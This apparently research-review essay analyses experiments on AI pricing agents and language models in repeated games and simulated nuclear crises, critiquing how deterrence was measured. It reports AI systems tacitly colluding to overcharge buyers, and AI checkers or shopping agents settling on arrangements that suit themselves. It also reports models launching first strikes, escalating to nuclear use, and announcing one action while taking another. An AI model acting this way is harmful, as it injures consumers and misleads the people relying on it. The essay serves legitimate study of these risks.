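Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs and reproduced the original result, with the one-round price cut unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 pairs the other cut its price, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern. The response could still be punishment, because a rule can punish any departure from the agreed price,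 but it would be strange to punish a rival for a price increase that makes it easier to undercut.

In 89 per cent of the new pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar pattern and took it as evidence that the programs could restore cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair will return to its old prices after any disturbance, so the return cannot show that the programs were punishing a cheat. The extra fall in prices after a small cut doesn't prove punishment either, because programs following a table of learned responses can pass through low prices on the way back.

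For their most damaging result, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the most profitable plan against each program's fixed strategy, including plans that keep changing price as the other responds. On average, such a plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program was already making. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that half of the sessions were in equilibrium. They believe that the earlier test looked for gains from a single change of price, while theirs covered whole plans. They also trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million rounds, but the gain was still 10.4 per cent in five pairs that they trained until the strategies stopped changing.

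The threat of punishment in these markets therefore seems to have been enough to deter a simple price cut but not the best available attack, which the programs never found. A more capable opponent might find it. However, the calculation assumes that the victim's strategy stays fixed, and a victim that kept learning might stop the losses.

The programs' strategies also depended on the partners they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with programs they had not trained with, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It recovered only if the programs kept learning, which took less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their trained programs against a scripted opponent that charged a high price until undercut and then retaliated forever, and 77 per cent of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

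*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts that programs learn to retaliate and tries to remove this behavior. Its training method penalizes a program for responding to a rival's past cheating and trains it on invented experiences in which cheating goes unpunished. The paper proves that punishment disappears if training settles at a certain kind of stable point. It does not claim that play then becomes competitive, so prices could stay high even without the threat of punishment that supposedly supports them.

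### Language models that set prices

If a round lasted a few minutes, Q-learning programs would need years of trading to learn these strategies, but language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in almost the same market for 300 rounds and instructed each, in everyday language, to maximize long-run profit. Each copy received the last 100 rounds of prices and its own notes, but was not told that its rival was a program.

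The researchers tried two instructions, with 21 runs of each. The one that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to a monopoly's. With the other, which mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged about 1.69, still well above 1.47.

To test whether the prospect of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. In 3,024 trials, this raised the model's next price by about 0.04 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. These effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92, but they show that a model's notes about retaliation affected the prices it set.

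The models' retaliation was weak. Under the instruction that produced the highest prices, a model lowered its price by only about 0.01 after its rival's dropped by 0.10, although the effect lasted for several rounds. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, they did not force price cuts. When they paired models with different instructions, the one that charged less earned more. The expectation of a price war may have done more to keep prices high than the retaliation itself.

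Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using only the instruction that had produced higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that such arrangements break down easily when the sellers differ. They made some copies of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods. Two patient copies charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, a patient and a short-sighted copy charged 10 per cent more, and two short-sighted copies charged almost no more. When one copy had less information about its rival's past prices, the markup was 7 per cent. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger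 model led and the smaller one followed.

Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 per cent above with four and 3 per cent above with five. The high prices depended on patience and information, as deterrence would. But Keppo and colleagues did not try to establish why the models chose those prices, so it remains unclear whether the models were deterring one another.

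### Why a price war could deter

To the extent that the pricing programs deterred each other, their market made it easy. Each program saw every price after every round, so it could detect a price cut and identify which rival had made it. The programs competed repeatedly, and a price cut did not weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. In a version where a firm entered and left the market at random, Calvano and colleagues found that punishments were milder and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

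The programs could also make hundreds of thousands of mistakes while learning, and a price war cost a firm only part of its profit for a few rounds. Nuclear states cannot learn about retaliation by trial and error.

Most importantly, neither firm could eliminate the other. A lone seller in this market could earn about 55 per round, compared with 32 for each of two firms charging 1.78. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm would have gained by earning nothing for ten rounds if that removed its rival for good, so placing a high value on future profits would have encouraged attack.

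### The cost to buyers

When both firms raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.78, together they gain about 20 per round, while buyers lose about 27 in consumer surplus. No one receives the difference, because some customers who would have bought at the lower price now buy nothing. Buyers in this game have no way to punish the firms, so their losses don't upset the equilibrium.

Harm of this kind may already occur outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. Researchers can observe the stations' prices but not the strategies behind them. Competition law offers limited protection because it mostly targets explicit agreements, and these programs make none. Fish and colleagues note that merchants could each use a language model in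 good faith and still end up overcharging their customers.

Buyers who use their own AI systems may not be safe either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of language models that shop for people. Having AI systems check each other carries a similar risk, because the systems may settle on an arrangement that suits them and not the people relying on them.

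## Language models in a repeated security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of the same language model play a repeated game. In each period, both copies chose "attack" or "do nothing" without seeing each other's choice. If either attacked, the game stopped after that period. The prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma, without giving numbers. The best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by both doing nothing, then both attacking, then doing nothing while the other attacked. No game ran for more than ten periods, but Chupilkin told the models in the basic prompt only that the number of periods was unknown.

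Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send non-binding public messages. Each of four models played 20 games in each version, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage that ended in war, meaning that at least one agent attacked.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Ten known periods | Messages |
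|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Across all versions of the game, GPT-5's games ended in war 96.3 per cent of the time and Sonnet's 32.5 per cent. In the basic game, the two models behaved in almost opposite ways under identical rules. Both behaviours can be equilibria, just as peace and endless cheating can both be equilibria in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

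Most wars started in the first period, including 51 of the 52 in the basic game. Of the 29 basic games without a war in that period, 28 stayed peaceful to the end. The experiment therefore mostly measured one decision, which each agent made before seeing its rival act. Both agents attacked in 27 of the basic game's wars, and only one did in the other 25.

### Reasons for attacking first

The models wrote out their reasoning with each choice. GPT-5 justified one first-period attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is the maximin rule, which picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule does not depend on how likely that result is, so an agent that follows it will attack even a rival that is almost certain to hold back. In the same game, Sonnet reasoned that restraint was a way to find out whether lasting cooperation was possible.

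Chupilkin sorted these explanations by recurring phrases. In the basic game, models argued for cooperating because the end was unknown in 50.8 per cent of explanations, and for attacking as a precaution in 27.9 per cent. The count overstates how common cooperative reasoning was, because a game that stayed peaceful for ten periods produced 20 explanations and a first-period war produced two. Sonnet's 20 peaceful games produced about 60 per cent of the basic game's explanations. Chupilkin also warns against treating the explanations as direct evidence of what caused the choices, since the models generated them under instructions.

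With three agents, the share of precautionary explanations rose to 34.4 per cent. The agents also became more aggressive. About 62 per cent ended the game by attacking, compared with 49 per cent in the basic game. Even without this increase, wars would be more likely with three agents because there is one more agent that might attack. All three attacked in 33 of the 65 wars, two attacked in 18, and one attacked alone in 14. An agent that holds back has to trust two rivals. If it thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, and that they choose independently, it should expect both to hold back 64 per cent of the time.

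### A known last period

When the agents knew that there would be ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, including all of Sonnet's. The standard explanation is backward induction. Suppose that an attack ends the game, and that attacking a peaceful rival is worth 5, a period of peace 3, mutual attack 1 and being attacked 0. In period ten there are no later payoffs to lose, so both agents attack and get 1. In period nine, an agent facing a peaceful rival gets 5 by attacking, but only 4 by holding back (3 now and 1 in period ten), so it attacks. If the rival attacks in period nine, attacking is still better, by 1 to 0. The same comparison applies in every earlier period, so both agents attack at the start.

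Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period, as predicted. Another 18 ended between periods three and nine, and only one reached period ten before anyone attacked. Both agents attacked in 52 of the wars. About 27 per cent of the explanations in this version used backward induction, up from about 1 per cent in the basic game. Gemini's output included a backward induction from period ten to period one, which gave attacking from the start as the only subgame-perfect plan.

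The ranking of outcomes does not justify that conclusion. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the usual result for a game with a known last round, but one step of the proof assumes that the present choice does not affect future payoffs. In Chupilkin's game an attack eliminates future payoffs, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. For example, payoffs of 4 for a successful attack, 3 for peace, 2 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked keep the same order. With these payoffs, an agent facing a peaceful rival in period nine gets 4 by attacking, but 3 plus 2 by waiting. Peace through period nine, followed by war in period ten, is then an equilibrium. The prompt also did not specify whether agents received the peace payoff once or in every period. The models may have applied a familiar textbook argument without checking that it fitted this game.

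People's cooperation tends to last longer, collapsing near the end of such games, as *SODE* (2026) notes in a review of human experiments. Some language models also cooperate for longer than the four that Chupilkin tested. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) examined 25 models in 7,668 ten-round sequences and found that some still cooperated most of the time in the final round, when people do so only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Fairness and mutual benefit appeared in these models' reasoning, though the study could not rule out that they simply failed to apply backward induction.

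Hiding the number of rounds from the models makes a large difference. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing when it would end, and they cooperated about 90 per cent of the time through the last round. The paper's first version described this as a departure from backward induction, but the second withdrew the claim because players can't reason backwards from the last round if they don't know which round that is.

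### Peace before anyone had read a message

Allowing the agents to exchange messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, and the agents did use messages to bargain. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would have ruled out surprise attacks. Some GPT-5 agents instead announced that they were attacking. Sonnet agents praised the partnership, and Gemini agents stressed the joint gains from continuing it.

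The timing of the wars does not fit this explanation well. Agents could read a rival's message only in the period after it was sent, yet 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in period one. The basic game had 51 wars in period one, so the whole reduction came before any agent had read a message. Of the 47 games with a public channel that were still peaceful after period one, 46 stayed that way, about the same proportion as without the channel. Every version asked the models to write a message, so the difference in period one probably came from the prompt's description of the channel as public. Expecting its message to be read may have been enough to make a model choose peace.

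Both agents attacked in only 7 of the 34 wars in this version, and Chupilkin infers that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. A simpler explanation is that agents attacked less often overall, with the share that attacked falling by about half, from 49 to 26 per cent. If two agents choose independently, halving each one's chance of attacking cuts the chance that both attack to a quarter, which roughly matches the fall in mutual attacks from 27 to 7.

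Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested messages more fairly by showing them before each move. Pairs of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each game, messages raised the share of rounds in which both models cooperated by at least 25 percentage points. Messages also reduced the rate at which a model switched its action from one round to the next, from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

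Some of that steadiness did not depend on what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues replayed past decisions from the model Qwen and replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text. The real message lowered the expected rate of switching by about 13 points, and the irrelevant text lowered it by about 7. For another model, Falcon, the two had nearly the same effect. Messages also made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all five described the game as a social or team situation. Chupilkin's robustness checks compared models but kept the prompt's wording fixed, so they could not detect sensitivity to wording.

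### An attack that nobody can answer

Nobody in Chupilkin's game can retaliate after an attack, because the attack ends the game. The attacker's only cost is the peace it would otherwise have enjoyed. With payoffs of 5 for attacking and 3 for each period of peace, an agent facing a peaceful rival gains by holding back if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which means that its discount factor δ must be at least 0.4. Permanent retaliation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma required 0.5. The threshold is lower here because the attacker gets nothing after the game ends, whereas a cheater facing retaliation still gets 1 per round.

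Fear can lead to an attack even above the threshold. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and expects lasting peace if neither side attacks in the first period. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will attack immediately is 50 per cent or less.

The models had no such threshold to apply because they saw only a ranking of outcomes. The required discount factor is 0.25 if a successful attack is worth 4, but about 0.67 if it is worth 9. The models also had to guess how likely another period was. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-5 attacked too readily or Sonnet was too trusting.

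The defender had no means of deterring an attack, so the 65 per cent war rate does not measure how often deterrence fails. The game is closer to a surprise attack that completely disarms its victim, and its results suggest that several models will choose such an attack when a prompt ranks it as the best outcome. *Age of LLM* (2026), which tested models in a strategy game with nuclear weapons, had a similar problem. It first described its results as a "failure of deterrence", then withdrew that description because the game's rules had largely produced the results. Its prompt had also ranked destroying the enemy's base above peace, which counted only as a draw.

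### Games in which the victim can retaliate

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players could retaliate. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and language models made 31,949 decisions. In most tournaments the models played each other and ten fixed programs, including tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move, and the grim trigger, which always defects once its opponent has defected. Programs and models that scored well became more numerous in the next phase of the tournament, and those that scored badly died out.

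A match ended after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament, and the models knew the figure. For a player that cares only about its total score, these probabilities amount to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Permanent retaliation can deter cheating at 0.9 and 0.75 but not at 0.25. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as this predicts, cooperating 85, 77 and 2 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88, 87 and 96 per cent of the time. In the tournament with the shortest matches, no GPT-4o mini players remained by the third of five phases, while the number of Gemini players rose from 2 of 24 to 16.

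Gemini made one of its rare attempts to cooperate in those short matches after miscalculating the expected length of a match as four rounds, when it was 1.33.

Both models usually retaliated. When the chance of the match ending was 10 per cent, Gemini cooperated only 3 per cent of the time in the round after an opponent cheated it, and GPT-4o mini 16 per cent. Retaliation deterred them less reliably. Gemini kept testing opponents by cheating, so it averaged 22 points per match against the grim trigger, compared with 38 against a more forgiving program. The grim trigger could not announce its rule, so opponents could discover the punishment only by triggering it. Even announced threats may fail, as they usually did in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

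In the final tournament, three models played mostly against one another and cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time after being cheated, yet its numbers still grew slightly. It evidently did not need to retaliate harshly against opponents that cooperated so often. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small, cheap models, so the differences between companies may not hold for stronger ones.

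Newer models cooperate much less when they will not meet again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games where a player can gain by cheating. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models' average payoff was 7 when they played once and 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly with an 80 per cent chance of another round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing that chance to 70 or 90 per cent made little difference. This fits the theory, because the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in that game once the chance of another round reaches 50 per cent.

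Punishment by strangers worked less well. When the models met a new partner each round and could see its record, the average payoff was 32, and it fell to 23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models cheated at least 80 per cent of the time against a partner that had just cheated someone else. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit. Binding arrangements did better than either kind of retaliation, with payoffs of 70 when the models could hand their choice to a mediator with a published plan and 80 when they could sign enforceable contracts to pay one another.

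Punishment can also backfire when the punisher has to pay for it. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone, and some versions then let players pay to fine one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that most models bought fines in nearly every run, and that contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on them. Two models never bought any, and their contributions did not change. This is a correlation across 11 models, so the fines may have reduced contributions, or falling contributions may have prompted the fines.

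*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests why fines might do harm. Among people, the chance to fine others raises contributions considerably by the last round, but among the models it lowered them slightly. Several models fined high contributors more than low contributors, which removes the incentive to contribute. A model with 32 billion parameters fined low contributors instead, so fining the wrong players may be a weakness of smaller models.

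## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The models in those games had few possible moves and little to threaten each other with. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states and let them threaten, bluff and fight for up to 40 turns per game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once. Across 329 turns, they wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Most threats failed to make the rival back down, and news sites reported that AI systems had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The game's rules explain much of both results.

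### One turn of the game

Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, while Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. The two states were fighting over territory, and a side that got 5 points ahead won outright. In each turn, each model chose from the same 30 options without seeing the other's choice. Payne gave every option a score but showed the models only the descriptions.

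| Hidden value | Number of options | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | 1 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
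| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | 1 | All-out nuclear war |

Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how the models made their choices. Both had been told that defeat would destroy their governments, and the game was due to end after turn 20. Each model first assessed the situation and its rival's honesty. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced. In turn 18, for example, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Each model then forecast its rival's move, and Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack. Finally, each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. GPT-5.2, which was losing, signalled a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, and this time its action matched its signal.

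The simulation then revealed both actions, moved territory towards the side that had acted at the higher level, in proportion to the gap, and reduced both sides' forces. Every nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs, and only the side whose action had escalated learned that it was an accident. In turn 19 an accident raised GPT-5.2's strikes by three rungs, to all-out nuclear war, and the game ended.

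Under this procedure, a model saw its rival's signal only after both had acted, so a signal could warn the rival about later turns but could not deter the action the rival was choosing at the time.

### Threats that rarely made a rival back down

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from warnings upwards, after which the rival had another turn. The rival moved to a lower level after 25 per cent of them. For actions at 450 or above, he reports this rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in another. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival de-escalated after 27 per cent.

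These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often models moved to a lower level after conventional actions. Nuclear threats had some restraining effect if that figure was only 10 per cent, but made matters worse if it was 40 per cent.

Payne argues that the few successful threats came from models that had already shown they would act. The conditional threats offer little support for this. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and often failed to follow through, while Claude made 34 and usually did follow through. Yet rivals de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. Claude's record affected what rivals wrote about it but hardly changed what they did in the next turn.

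No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times, about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation. Territory went to the side that acted at the higher level, so a concession could only widen the gap between the two sides' levels and lose more territory.

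### How restraint invited attack

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its rivals learned to rely on this. In turn 13 of one game, GPT-5.2 threatened "appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons. Claude, which was already using a nuclear weapon, judged that it was time to break GPT-5.2's resolve, pressed on and won.

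Rivals could believe GPT-5.2's promise of restraint but not its threats, so those trying to gain territory had little reason to hold back. Its larger share of nuclear power in these games did not help, because rivals did not expect GPT-5.2 to use it. Restraint worked much better when the other side was restrained too. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning, and neither gained as much as half a point of territory.

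Claude built a different reputation. Its actions below 200 matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced. Its rivals could see this pattern in the record they received each turn but did not adjust to it. In one final turn against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would deploy nuclear weapons but instead threatened to destroy cities.

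Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's results. It won six of its eight games with a fixed last turn, and its average action rose from 78 to 200. In the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would set off a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind in the fifteenth and last turn, used a nuclear weapon and won.

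Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that certain defeat overcame it. The deadline may have had a more direct effect, because an attack in the last turn cannot bring retaliation, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. The deadline games also had more extreme stories, including threats of annihilation and regime change, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

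Payne also claims that conflict came faster when both sides believed each other's threats. His main example is the game between two copies of Claude, which he says reached nuclear use by turn 4. At that point, however, the copies had apparently gone no further than nuclear warnings and deployments. One of them wrote in turn 5 that both sides had entered "nuclear signaling territory", and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Payne's comparison table also lists the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 as turning nuclear in turn 6, although that game never went beyond a warning.

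The claim also rests on very few games. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they stayed at peace. The Gemini copies found each other much less credible and reached the nuclear level in the first turn. A rival's credibility seems to have mattered less than its expected actions.

### What the rules rewarded

A real nuclear attacker may lose its cities even if it wins the territory it wanted. In Payne's simulation, a side at war lost some of its forces and perhaps its lead, but deaths did not affect its score. A model that launched an all-out attack while its rival chose a milder action gained territory by the widest possible margin. The game counted the outcome as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. The simulation therefore lacked much of the −50 that deterred the attacker in the first section's calculation.

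Another rule encouraged the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than the ordinary nuclear threat at 350 until one side had carried out a nuclear strike, after which it counted in full. Payne wanted threats to require proof of willingness, but the rule also gave a model a reason to carry out a nuclear strike.

The scenarios discouraged backing down. In one, weakness would cause allies to defect, and in another, the side with less territory at the deadline would lose everything. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, in a scenario that included the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." The prompt also stated that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action, so Gemini's choice was the one the prompt recommended. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario,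 doubted the intelligence behind the warning and began by returning its forces to their original positions.

In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as people do. He may be right, but this experiment is a poor test of that idea, because a model that knew it was playing a game and was trying to win would also have had reason to escalate.

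Accidents in the simulation could only escalate a crisis, whereas real accidents can also prevent an attack, as when an order goes astray or a weapon fails. They happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their rival that an escalation had been unintended, but no model did. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate and took them as evidence of the other side's character. Some of the models' later, deliberate escalation may therefore have been a response to accidents.

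Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning at 950 in one and the strikes at 725 in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that Payne still cites GPT-5.2 as having "proved willing" to reach all-out war, and that his charts count accidents among the models' actions. Elsewhere in his paper, Payne states clearly that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Press reports added to the confusion, with Jacobs presenting the accidents as actions the models chose against their own reasoning.

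The critique attributes part of the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 to luck, which is plausible. Claude reached the threat to cities (850, two rungs below all-out war) ten times. If each threat had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and an accident was equally likely to raise the level by one, two or three rungs, the chance that none of the ten would lead to all-out war was only about 50 per cent. GPT-5.2's two accidents also came in the final turns of games that it won against Gemini, so they may have improved its record under deadlines.

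### Deterrence and compellence inside a crisis

Payne concludes that the models used nuclear weapons for compellence and rarely for deterrence. In practice the two are easy to confuse, because the same threatened strike can serve both purposes. Threatening to strike unless an opponent withdraws is compellence, while threatening to strike if it advances any further is deterrence, even in the middle of a war.

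A threat meant to compel works only if the rival changes course, whereas a threat meant to deter works if the rival stays where it is. Payne's count of conditional threats groups rivals that held steady with rivals that escalated, and together they make up 73 per cent of the total. Some of those threats may therefore have deterred escalation.

A player can take territory without compelling anyone, though Payne equates the two in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary of the study. In the game that GPT-5.2 won by threatening Claude's cities, Claude did not agree to give anything up. The scoring rule transferred the territory because GPT-5.2 had acted at a higher level, which is closer to seizing land by force than to compellence. If compellence means getting a rival to comply, the low rates of de-escalation are evidence that the models were bad at it.

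The study gives even less information about the crises that deterrence prevents, because every game began with a crisis and an aggressor. Suppose that nuclear threats dissuade 80 of 100 rivals from starting a dispute. The other 20, who doubt the threats or badly want the prize, go ahead, and further threats persuade five of them to back down. Someone who studied only the 20 crises would report a success rate of 25 per cent, although threats had worked on 85 of the 100 rivals. The Cold War record, by contrast, contains many years without an attack but little proof that threats were the reason.

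Testing deterrence would require games that begin in peace, where either side can leave the other alone and still do well. Researchers could then give the potential victim a secure means of retaliation in half the games and compare how often the other side attacked. In Payne's games, both sides always had nuclear weapons, so the results cannot show whether the models would have attacked more readily without them.

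### What the 95 per cent refers to

Payne's paper reports the same percentage for two different findings. Both sides issued at least a nuclear warning in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent, and 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to the warnings, but the release also quotes Payne giving the figure for tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the figure for tactical use and reports a nuclear detonation in 20 of 21 matches.

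The two findings can both be true. Claude reached the level of tactical use in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent, counting each copy separately when a model played itself. The total is 32 of 42 appearances, enough for at least one model to have reached that level in 20 games. The remaining game would be the peaceful one between two copies of GPT-5.2.

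Even so, the "tactical use" category overstates how often nuclear weapons were fired. It includes every action at 450 or above on the ladder, including the threats to cities at 850 and 950, which do not involve firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A game could therefore count towards the 95 per cent because of a threat alone.

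Measuring escalation by the percentage of games also makes rare choices look common, because each game includes many choices. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model acted at 450 or above in at most 11 per cent of its choices, including accidents. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two models together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 5 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 80 per cent of games would include at least one such choice. At 11 per cent, about 97 per cent would. The percentage of games matters if a single nuclear strike is a catastrophe, but it does not mean that the models usually chose to strike.

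Payne calls these rates remarkably high by historical standards, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But he had no human players to compare with the models, and people behave differently in games than in office. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that wargames give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action.

### Earlier experiments

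Concern about language models in wargames dates from the GPT-4 generation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes a human comparison, which Payne's study lacks. It compared language models with 214 national security experts in a US-China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. The models simulated the human players, and describing those players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. These results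 are useful warnings about the models of the time, but the experiments differ too much from Payne's to show whether models became more or less aggressive between 2024 and 2026.

### The same models with different instructions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in short written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The format did not reward winning. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats.

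Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent. If each of 31 choices in a long crisis carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the benchmark, between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers were nuclear, and most models' nuclear answers were mainly threats. In Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the level of tactical use in every game. Part of this gap comes from counting games instead of single choices, but the tasks also differed. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 had to make a recommendation, while in Payne's simulation it had a rival, a score and a date by which it would lose.

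Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A model that answers the same question differently may well play the same crisis differently a second time, so the character that Payne assigns to each model from 14 appearances could be partly chance. The country also mattered, with seven of the eight models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when sentences were added about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

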